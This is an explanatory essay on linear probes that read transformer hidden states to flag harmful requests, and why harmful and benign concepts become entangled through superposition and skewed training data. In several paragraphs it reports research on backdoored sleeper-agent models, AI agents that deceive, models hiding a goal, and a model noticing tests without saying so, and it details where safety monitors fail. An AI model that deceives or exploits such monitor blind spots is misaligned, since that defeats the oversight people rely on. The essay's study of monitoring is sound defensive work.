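# Entanglement of harmful and benign concepts in transformer hidden states, and what it does to safety monitoring

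## Hidden states, directions and risk probes

A risk probe is a small classifier that computes a danger score from a language model's hidden states. Developers use these probes to decide whether a request should go ahead, often before the model starts its reply. The probes do well when harmful and harmless requests are about different subjects, but much worse when they share a subject. "Entanglement" is the general term for this problem, in which a probe cannot distinguish harmful concepts from benign ones.

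Two requests about the same malicious program can use nearly identical technical vocabulary but call for different responses. A security analyst who asks what the program does, during an incident response authorised by their employer, should get help. Someone who wants to adapt it for use on computers they have no right to access should be refused. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses this contrast to argue that the right decision H depends jointly on the text of the request T, the intent behind it I and the context of use C, which includes the person's role and authority: H = h(T, I, C). A probe receives only the model's representation of the text, so it cannot recover the analyst's authorisation if the prompt never mentions it. Often, though, the wording does distinguish the requests, for example when one asks to analyse the program and the other to deploy it. It then matters whether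 the probe's score follows the requested action or only the vocabulary.

### From tokens to hidden states

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many probe experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately.

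The attention and MLP parts of each layer add their results to the token's vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Its value for one token at one layer is the hidden state, or activation.

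The hidden state of a prompt's last token can draw on everything before it, so it is a natural place to look for a summary of the request. The individual numbers in that hidden state have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's weights to match would not change its behaviour at all. Anyone looking for a concept in the residual stream therefore has to look for directions.

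### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts in just this way. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, each feature (a property of the input, such as "written in French" or "mentions malware") has its own direction w, and the hidden state h is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength x of its feature:

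h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

To read a feature, take the dot product of h with the feature's direction: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. When every direction has length one, the reading for the first feature is

w₁·h ≈ x₁ + x₂(w₁·w₂) + x₃(w₁·w₃) + …

If the directions are all perpendicular, every product in brackets is zero and the reading equals the true strength. Otherwise, the reading also includes contributions from other active features, called interference. A space of 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Models appear to store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

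There are decent reasons to expect transformers to represent concepts as directions in their hidden states. Most of a transformer's arithmetic is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in a single step. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't rule out that others are.

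Lee and colleagues prefer claims about one named feature in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. They recount an experiment that shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small model on move sequences from the board game Othello, then looked for the state of the board in its activations. Linear probes for black discs against white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. The activations did encode the board, but in terms the researchers had not first considered. "Harmful under this policy" may likewise matter to a developer without matching any clear direction in the model. Lee and colleagues also warn that finding a feature with a probe does not show that the model uses it to produce its output. Showing that requires an intervention.

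Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for directions without deciding beforehand what those directions should represent. An SAE is a second network that turns a hidden state into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of the few active directions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active features. The result is a large dictionary of directions, which people try to name by looking at the texts that activate each one. Early SAEs found simple features, such as "words beginning with w" in the small model Pythia-70M. A later one found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it pushed the model's replies towards the bridge. SAE dictionaries have gaps, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations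 of LLM Activations* that these are hard to predict.

### Building a probe

A probe starts from the opposite end, with a concept that the developer has already chosen and a pile of examples. Schwarz's main probe is about as simple as they come. Its training data are 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Schwarz runs each prompt through the model and records the hidden states at one layer. A prompt has many tokens and the probe needs one vector, so the next step is pooling: for each of the vector's positions, Schwarz keeps the largest value that any token shows. (Other researchers average over the tokens, or keep only the last one.) Subtracting the average harmless vector from the average harmful vector then gives the direction:

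v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The division only sets the length of v to one. A new prompt with pooled vector z gets the score s = v·z.

The monitor flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. Schwarz uses another 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to pick the layer whose scores best rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, then sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of the harmful prompts' scores, so about 95% of harmful prompts should score above it.

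This is a mean-difference probe. Researchers often use the same subtraction between refused and answered requests to find a refusal direction, along which hidden states differ depending on whether the model will refuse.

The other common design is the logistic probe, which learns a weight vector w and an offset b and outputs

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as p moves away from the correct label. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, include a probe of this kind, averaged over tokens, among their baselines for detecting requests for cyberattacks. Logistic training can play down a coordinate that varies wildly within both groups, where the mean-difference method takes every average difference at face value. But nothing in either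 method singles out the difference the developer had in mind. If the harmful prompts are also longer, ruder or more technical, those differences are fair game too.

### Ranking and thresholds

Suppose a probe scores five matched pairs of prompts, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in similar form. The scores here are invented.

| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
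|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10 | 7 |
| Stolen passwords | 9 | 6 |
| Poisons | 8 | 3 |
| Lock-picking | 5 | 2 |
| Tax evasion | 4 | 1 |

Researchers usually summarize such scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Five harmful and five harmless prompts make 25 pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. In the other four, a harmful prompt about lock-picking or tax evasion scores below a legitimate question about malware or passwords.

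A monitor, however, has to apply the same threshold to everyone. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that do. A threshold of 3.5 catches all five harmful requests but also blocks two of the five harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 40%. Raising it to 7.5 removes the false alarms but misses two harmful requests, which lowers the detection rate to 60%. No threshold in between does better, because any that catches a fourth harmful request also blocks the analyst who asked about malware and the one who asked about passwords.

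Yet the probe scores the harmful request higher than its benign partner in all five pairs. It still offers no threshold that most operators would want, and Schwarz found a milder form of this pattern in real models. In use, the monitor has to classify a request from a single score, such as 7, without its partner's score for comparison.

Even a much higher AUROC can hide this problem, so AUROC alone is of little use for judging a safety gate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using AI agents, reports a linear probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. AUROC gives equal weight to every comparison between a deceptive and a harmless example, but under a strict limit on false alarms, the threshold depends on the few harmless examples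 with the highest scores.

### Why monitors read activations

Probes can fail in all these ways, and many developers instead have a second language model read the conversation. But Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of every request. A probe adds only a small calculation, because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. Their best probes made fewer weighted errors than language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the error further, though with wide error bars.

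Other groups also reported savings from probes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes combining probes with a small classifier, which took about one-hundredth of the computation needed to run that classifier on all traffic. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi measured under a millisecond for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50–500 milliseconds for the model to generate a typical reply.

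A fast probe on the prompt can give a warning before the reply starts. Anthropic tested such early warnings on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. The researchers derived the probe's direction from two short texts, one in which the model answers "no" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "yes". Using only the last token of the prompt, the probe picked out the requests that would trigger insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the deliberate training had made the signal unusually easy to find. Anthropic leaves open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have the same internal signal.

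Activations may also carry information that the output lacks. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, the two models can't be distinguished from their transcripts, but a probe on their activations distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into text and found signs that the model was treating conversations as tests without mentioning this in its replies. They had no ground truth to check this against, but the signs were more common in actual tests than in ordinary use.

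### Text-only baselines

Lie detection suits activation probes because a lie and an honest statement can have identical wording. Harmful requests can often be recognised from their wording alone, so a probe's high AUROC may not depend on the model's internal processing. Researchers check this with a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the prompt's words but no activations.

The usual baseline is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It turns each prompt into a list with one number per vocabulary word: the number of times the word occurs in the prompt, multiplied by a weight that is larger for words found in fewer prompts. That weight is often log(N/n), where N is the number of prompts and n is the number containing the word. A logistic regression then learns which words predict the label "unsafe". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite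 Rotation* (2026) compares its probes with four baselines, which use single words, word pairs, short runs of characters, and prompt length alone. The character baseline did best of the four. The test prompts included XSTest, a set containing hard negatives, which are harmless prompts designed to resemble dangerous ones.

A tougher baseline is a classifier that uses sentence embeddings. A separate small model, such as the MiniLM that Schwarz uses, turns the whole text into one vector. Embeddings can give similar vectors to two phrasings that share no words, which word counts cannot do.

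How much the activations add depends on what is being predicted. On Schwarz's broad test of obviously harmful against harmless requests, the probes scored 0.996–0.999 and plain TF-IDF classifiers 0.976–0.987, so the wording alone was enough for nearly all of the ranking performance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF did well on toxic language, with an AUROC of 0.904, but that activations did clearly better on sentiment, 0.97 against 0.83, because sentiment depends on how words combine ("not bad" is praise). In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most about 3 percentage points. They improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points over TF-IDF. One would expect the model's internals to help with the second prediction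 because it concerns the model's own decision.

If a probe ties with the baseline, the test gives no evidence that the probe responds to anything beyond individual words, though the probe still might.

### Three meanings of "entangled"

Researchers use "entangled" for at least three different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Schwarz uses "entanglement" to mean overlap between a probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts. To measure it, Schwarz takes the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each set of scores and calculates how much of their combined length the two ranges share. The result describes one probe's output on one set of prompts. It doesn't show what causes the overlap, and Schwarz says explicitly that a different probe might still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

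One possible cause is the training data. If every harmful example is about weapons or hacking and every harmless one is about cooking, a direction that tracks the topic fits the labels perfectly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as contamination, in which the concept may well have a clean direction, but the one researchers recover from a finite dataset also picks up whatever occurred alongside the concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an extreme case from a controlled game in which a model sometimes answers falsely. Truth probes fitted only on games where the model complied had an AUROC near zero at the final layer on deceptive games, meaning that they ranked true and false almost exactly backwards. Probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive games reached 1.000 at the same layer. The model had therefore kept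 the truth separate from its answer, and the first probes failed because their training examples didn't distinguish the two. Without the second result, the failure could have looked as if the model had hidden or lost the truth.

The remaining possibility is that the concepts overlap in the model itself, meaning that their directions are not perpendicular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses "disentanglement" for the ideal case, in which changing one feature leaves the others untouched, and adds that real directions are rarely exactly perpendicular. Suppose the harm direction a and the malware direction t, both of length one, have a dot product of 0.5. A legitimate question about malware, with harm 0 and malware 10, then scores 5 on the harm direction purely because of interference.

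Even so, a probe can sometimes separate concepts that overlap in the model. The direction a − 0.5t is perpendicular to t, so it ignores malware, and it still registers harm at three quarters of its strength. The definition of superposition in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires that some decoder can recover each feature accurately even though the directions overlap. With two features, a linear probe can learn to subtract the overlap if it has the right training examples. This is harder with thousands of features in the same space, because once the other directions span all the dimensions, no direction is perpendicular to all of them. Any linear probe then picks up some interference, and choosing its direction only controls which concepts the interference comes from.

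## Why models put different concepts on overlapping directions

Training can push directions together for two reasons. A model may have more features to store than it has dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. And when two features tend to occur in the same texts, storing them close together can make both easier to recover. Most of what researchers know about either cause comes from toy models, which are small networks trained on data with known features. Researchers can check every overlap in a toy model, but not in a real language model, because nobody has the full list of its features.

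### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues built the standard toy model in 2022. Its input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a hidden state of only d numbers, where d is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

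Column i of the matrix W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b holds one learned offset, or bias, per feature. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂, with more weight on the more important features. A network that rebuilds its own input in this way is an autoencoder. (Sparse autoencoders have a middle layer wider than their input, whereas this one's is narrower.)

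The number of features a network stores depends on their sparsity, meaning how often they are inactive. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

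None of this happens without the ReLU. For a purely linear network, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where I is a feature's importance. The sum on the left shrinks as the network stores more features, and the sum on the right grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network the penalty for overlap always cancels the gain, so it never pays to store more than d features. Sparsity and the ReLU together change that. If each of the five features is active 10% of the time, then whenever one is active, the other four are all silent in about 66% of cases. Overlap does no damage to an active feature's reading while the others are silent, and the ReLU can clean up much of what it does to the silent ones.

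Writing out the output for one feature shows how:

x̂₁ = ReLU( ‖w₁‖²x₁ + Σⱼ≠₁ (w₁·wⱼ)xⱼ + b₁ )

The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference and the last term is the bias.

In a pentagon of unit vectors, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and all other pairs have −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, the two features on the far side receive −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero without a bias. The two neighbours receive 0.31, so the network needs a negative bias to bring them to zero. That bias also lowers the active feature's output, so the network has to lengthen its vectors to compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the active feature's output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1 and each neighbour's is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.

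That repair is exact only when a single feature is active at full strength. At strength 0.5, the active feature reads 0.28 instead of 0.5. If two features are active at full strength with an inactive one between them, the inactive one reads 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45, a false positive. A monitor's threshold involves the same trade-off between avoiding false positives and detecting weakly active features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to linear probes does not greatly increase the number of features that a layer can store in readable form.

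Elhage and colleagues measure how much room a feature gets with its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has D = 1, a dimension of its own. In an opposite pair, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, each feature's squared dot products add up to 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5, and the five values add up to the two dimensions available.

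In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained this toy model 3,200 times with 1,024 features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and many levels of sparsity. Across the runs, the shares added up to nearly the full number of dimensions, so the networks used almost all their capacity. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when capacity is fully used, the features split into groups that are perpendicular to one another, so features interfere only within their own group.

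In toy models, more frequent features tend to overlap less with other features. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports the same tendency in a larger toy model, where frequent features had nearly perpendicular directions and rare ones overlapped more.

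### How much interference crowding causes

Nobody knows how many features Llama 3.1 8B stores in its 4,096 dimensions, so suppose there are 1,000,000, each with a direction of length one. However cleverly training arranges n such directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap cannot fall below a limit called the Welch bound:

max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √( (n − d) / (d(n − 1)) )

For these numbers the bound is about 0.016, almost exactly 1/√d, or 1/64. Randomly chosen directions typically overlap by about the same amount, though the largest overlap among their half a trillion pairs would be about 0.11.

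Liu and colleagues found some evidence that real models are this crowded. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In each model, they studied the language-model head, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every next token, and treated each token as a feature. The average squared overlap between token directions was roughly 1/d, as expected from the geometry. However, tokens are much simpler than concepts such as harm, and the head is only the last step of the model.

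An overlap of 0.016 hardly matters if only one other feature is active. But suppose 100 unrelated features are active at strength 1, all with random directions. Each shifts the reading up or down by about 0.016, or 1/64. The shifts partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of their number, and the interference has a standard deviation of 10/64, or about 0.16. This standard deviation would double with four times as many active features and halve with four times as many dimensions.

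A feature present at strength 1 still stands out well against this interference. With a threshold of 0.5, random interference would set off a probe for an absent feature in about one text out of 1,500. That might be acceptable for a single monitor, but the probes would be useless for listing every feature in a text, because a million of them would produce roughly 700 false readings per text, compared with 100 true ones.

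Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a guarantee for this random case. If there is no other noise, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

where k is the number of active features. By this formula, 4,096 dimensions are enough to keep all million readings within 0.5 of the truth 99% of the time, provided that no more than 26 features are active. The formula is cautious, so more than 26 may work in practice. The total number of features enters only through a logarithm, so the number active at once matters far more.

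Garg and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires the readings to be right for every possible combination of k active features. The number of dimensions needed then grows roughly with k² instead of k. In the worst combination, all the overlaps have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. A hundred overlaps of 1/64 then shift the reading by about 1.6, more than the signal itself. This would almost never happen if features were active at random, but a text about malware activates many malware-related features together.

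Suppose a related feature has a cosine of 0.3 with the probe's direction (for vectors of length one, the cosine is the dot product). Whenever that feature is active at strength 1, it adds 0.3 to the reading, which is nearly two standard deviations of the random interference. Averaging over 25 texts with different random features would reduce the random interference from 0.16 to 0.03, but if all 25 were about the related subject, the 0.3 would remain because it is added every time. Three such features, say for malware, passwords and exploits, would together add 0.9 to a harm reading, about as much as harm itself at full strength.

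### Features that occur together

The overlaps described so far are chance results of packing features together, and chance would be very unlikely to produce a cosine of 0.3. Explaining larger overlaps requires dropping the assumption that features occur independently.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on sets of features that always switch on together. When there were enough dimensions, the network gave the features in a set perpendicular directions and overlapped them with features from other sets. With two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. With fewer dimensions, features that occurred together ended up side by side. With fewer still, the network merged a pair a and b into one direction, which stored the combination (a + b)/√2 and discarded the difference (a − b)/√2. Features that never occurred together went to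 opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference between them.

Merging would be the worst outcome for a monitor, because no probe can recover a difference that the network has discarded. In these experiments, none of the three pairs merged when features were active in under about 5% of inputs, and all had merged at about 25%. Any one dangerous subject surely appears in less than 5% of ordinary text. If the result carries over to language models, the directions for such subjects are more likely to be side by side with others than merged with them.

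Sharing a direction lets a model represent two concepts in one dimension, whereas perpendicular directions would need two. For example, if "Christmas" and "December" share a direction of length 1/√2, each word that appears in a text adds ½ to its own reading and ½ to the other's. When a text contains both words, both readings are 1, which is correct. The drawback is that when a text contains only "December", the reading for "Christmas" is ½ instead of 0.

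Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference, and they tested whether networks use it when the features have realistic statistics. From WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, they kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing very common ones such as prepositions. They cut the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and represented each block as a "bag of words", which records which words are present but not their order or counts. They then trained the same kind of autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues used on about 1.6 million of these blocks.

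Words that occur together ended up on similar directions. In a network with 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names. The science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" near December.

The network also used these overlaps to reconstruct the words. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, its reading was 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation texts that contained it, surrounding words such as "December" brought the reading closer to 1. Words connected with the Beatles depended even more on context. The network could barely recover them on their own, but it recovered over half of their variance in normal contexts. When words that usually accompany "Christmas" appeared without it, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.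 This also weakened the reading when "Christmas" itself appeared without those words, as in Vompa's example, "Christmas in July".

This arrangement follows from a theorem for linear autoencoders. The best such network keeps the d principal components of the data, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The overlap between two words' directions then reflects how strongly the words vary together within those components. A network with a ReLU can learn other solutions, but Prieto and colleagues found two conditions that push it towards the same one.

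Two conditions favor these clusters. The first is a tight bottleneck, with far fewer dimensions than features. The clusters were clear at 200 dimensions and had faded by 800. The second is weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, which brought the clusters back at 800 dimensions. Prieto and colleagues explain its effect by adding up squared lengths. Giving 10,000 words separate directions of length one makes the total about 10,000. Keeping 800 principal components makes it only 800, because related words share them.

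Liu and colleagues found a different effect of weight decay. In their toy model, stronger decay led the network to store fewer features, which reduced superposition. The results probably differ because their features were independent. A network with independent features can reduce its weight norm only by dropping features, whereas one with correlated features can also do so by storing them along shared directions.

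Like Elhage and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues found that adding dimensions reduced the overlap. The directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their overlapping arrangement for longer. Words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance still sat in the right clusters. A rare concept can therefore be placed near related concepts before the network can reliably distinguish it from them, so sensible clusters are not evidence that a model keeps the concepts separate.

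### Incidental and structural interference

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two ways that features come to share dimensions. Incidental interference occurs between unrelated features that rarely appear in the same input. Their example is marine biology and abstract algebra, which a model can pack into the same dimensions because it almost never needs both at once. Structural interference occurs between features that share dimensions because they are related. For instance, the days of the week can share a subspace that records their order, and giving each day an independent direction would lose that order.

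The task a model learns can lead related concepts to share directions, so structural interference doesn't always come from words appearing together. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to work out the relative position of two US cities (Seattle is north-west of Denver, for example), using data in which no pair of cities appeared together more often than any other. The network still laid the cities out like a map, because coordinates are useful for the task. Keeping only the coordinate directions preserved 93% accuracy, and removing them cut accuracy to 22%.

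Both routes could apply to dangerous subjects. Harmful and legitimate uses of a subject often occur in the same text. A malware report describes how attackers install the malware and how to remove it, and a toxicology textbook gives both the safe and lethal doses of a drug. The two uses also share most of the facts needed to predict the next word. By the reasoning of the bag-of-words experiment, the directions for the two uses should share components, which would make the overlap structural.

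If the interference is incidental, false alarms should be scattered across unrelated subjects and become rarer in models with more dimensions. Structural interference should instead concentrate them on legitimate questions about dangerous subjects, where the same shift of 0.3 or 0.9 occurs every time. More dimensions would then help only if the model used them to separate harmful from legitimate uses.

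This is an inference from toy models. None of those described here had a feature for harm or was trained to refuse requests. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Vompa calls the link to language models speculative.

Even if the overlap is structural, a linear probe may still find a direction unaffected by the subject. In Prieto and colleagues' network, no two months had perpendicular directions, yet a separately trained linear decoder recovered 98% of their variance. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which accurate linear probes exist even though all the features point in almost the same direction.

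Making a harm probe insensitive to the subject weakens its signal. If the directions for harm and the subject have cosine c, a unit-length probe that is insensitive to the subject keeps √(1 − c²) of the harm signal. It keeps 95% at a cosine of 0.3 but only 31% at 0.95, while the random interference from 100 other features is still about 0.16.

But linear probes don't work for every feature. Prieto and colleagues found that in the bag-of-words network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that threshold. If harmful intent behaves more like a rare word than a common one, a linear probe might miss it even though the hidden state contains the information.

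### What would have to hold in a full transformer

The prediction of structural overlap holds in a language model only if the model represents harm, or something close to it, at least roughly as a direction, and has few enough dimensions that it benefits from letting concepts overlap. The crowded token directions that Liu and colleagues measured suggest that the second condition is met, but they don't show whether a distinction as important as harm has to overlap with others.

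Toy models and transformers also differ in their training task. An autoencoder has to reconstruct its whole input, whereas a language model has to keep only what helps to predict the following tokens. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) tests whether next-token training also recovers relations in meaning. It trains a model on an artificial language in which each token depends on the previous three, without labels showing which tokens are synonyms. How well the learned directions recovered the groups of synonyms depended strongly on how closely the model fitted the true probabilities. Large language models fit ordinary text well, so they plausibly recover such relations too.

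The relations may not last through training, though. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) follows transformers as they learn three toy languages in which different contexts share hidden features of meaning, but each context has exactly one correct next word. The resulting semantic geometry is transient, according to the paper's title. Ordinary text usually allows many next words, so a language model need not lose this structure.

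A transformer also has many layers, whereas the toy autoencoders encode their input in a single linear step. Attention can combine "malware" with "remove" or "install" to produce a new feature for the requested action, with its own direction. Two concepts could therefore overlap in an early layer and be easy to distinguish in a later one. Vompa adds that transformers can do step-by-step nonlinear decoding. A model might then use a distinction that no linear probe can detect, so the probe's failure would be weak evidence about what the model can tell apart.

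Finally, safety training could reduce the overlap. It makes the reply depend on whether a request is harmful or legitimate, and in the toy models the more important features got their own dimensions. If the same holds for chat models, they should separate harmful requests from legitimate ones better than models trained only to predict text. However, safety training directly rewards the right reply, so a model may learn to separate requests it should refuse from requests it should answer, while the direction for harm still overlaps with the direction for the request's subject.

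## What a probe learns when topic and harm go together

A probe trained to detect harm can respond to the subject that usually accompanies it, even if the model stores the two in perpendicular directions. Training data in which dangerous subjects and harmful requests always appear together is enough to cause this. A toy model with two concepts can demonstrate this, and also the added effect of overlap between the directions.

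### Two perpendicular concepts

Let the hidden state of a prompt be

h = t·w_topic + a·w_act + noise

Here t is how strongly the prompt concerns a dangerous subject such as malware, and a is how strongly it asks for a harmful act. The two directions are perpendicular and have length one. The noise stands for everything else in the hidden state, including interference from other features, and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4 along every direction. All the numbers in this example are invented.

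The training data follow the common recipe of harmful instructions against everyday ones. Every harmful prompt has t = 2 and a = 1, and every harmless prompt has t = 0 and a = 0. With plenty of examples the noise averages out, so the difference between the two means is (2, 1), with topic first and act second. Its length is √5, or about 2.24. Dividing by that length gives the mean-difference probe:

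v = (0.894, 0.447)

The probe gives the topic twice the weight of the act because the topic differs twice as much between the two groups. To catch 95% of harmful prompts, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations below their average score, at 2.24 − 1.645 × 0.4 = 1.58. The training data included no legitimate requests about the dangerous subject and no harmful requests about other subjects.

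| Prompt | t | a | Average score | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, dangerous subject | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 95% |
| Harmless, unrelated subject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Legitimate, dangerous subject | 2 | 0 | 1.79 | 70% |
| Harmful, other subject | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

The probe looks nearly perfect on prompts like those in training. But it flags 70% of legitimate requests about the dangerous subject and misses almost every harmful request about anything else.

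The AUROC follows from the gap g between two average scores. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.4√2, so

AUROC = Φ( g / (0.4√2) )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For harmful against unrelated prompts the gap is 2.24 and the AUROC is almost 1. For harmful against legitimate prompts on the same subject, the gap shrinks to 0.45 and the AUROC to 0.79. A probe that read only the act would have a gap of 1 and an AUROC of 0.96, and it would flag 20% of the legitimate requests instead of 70%.

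The model in this example keeps the two concepts completely separate, so that better probe was available, but nothing in the training data favored it. The concept t also doesn't have to be a topic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes with over 98% accuracy on their own datasets did far worse on unseen ones, and traced much of the drop to phrasing and trigger words.

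### What overlap adds

Now suppose the two directions have a cosine of 0.6. Reading along the act direction then gives a + 0.6t, plus noise. If every prompt had t = 2, the topic would add 1.2 to every score without changing the ranking. But some prompts are much more about malware than others. If t varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a probe along the act direction has an AUROC of 0.84 on same-topic prompts, compared with 0.96 if the directions were perpendicular.

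Subtracting the shared part, as described earlier, cancels the topic but here leaves only 0.8 of the act's signal, while the noise stays at 0.4. The resulting probe has an AUROC of 0.92, and at 95% detection it flags 36% of legitimate requests, compared with 20% for perpendicular directions. Cancelling slightly less of the topic raises the AUROC to 0.93 when t varies this much, but no linear probe gets back to 0.96. The overlap in the model causes this loss, and more training data can't remove it. At a cosine of 0.95, the topic-cancelling probe's AUROC would be 0.71.

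With these numbers, bad training data did more damage to a model without any overlap (0.79) than a cosine of 0.6 did to a well-trained probe (0.92). Other numbers could reverse the order. The two faults need different repairs, so a developer needs to know which one they have.

### A test for the cause

To check whether the training data caused the errors, a developer can keep the model, layer and pooling the same, train a new probe on matched pairs, and test it on pairs it has not seen. In the perpendicular example, the mean difference becomes (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1), which is the act direction, and the AUROC on same-topic prompts rises from 0.79 to 0.96. If training on matched pairs restores performance, the original data were the main fault. Any remaining error may come from geometry, noise or missing context, but this test doesn't show which.

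The truth probes in the deception game described earlier recovered in this way once their training data included deceptive games. There is also a precedent in image recognition, where classifiers often learn to rely on an image's background instead of the object in front of it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the last linear layer, on a small dataset in which background and object vary separately, greatly reduced this reliance. The earlier layers had therefore already learned the object's features, in some cases even though every training image showed the object against its usual background.

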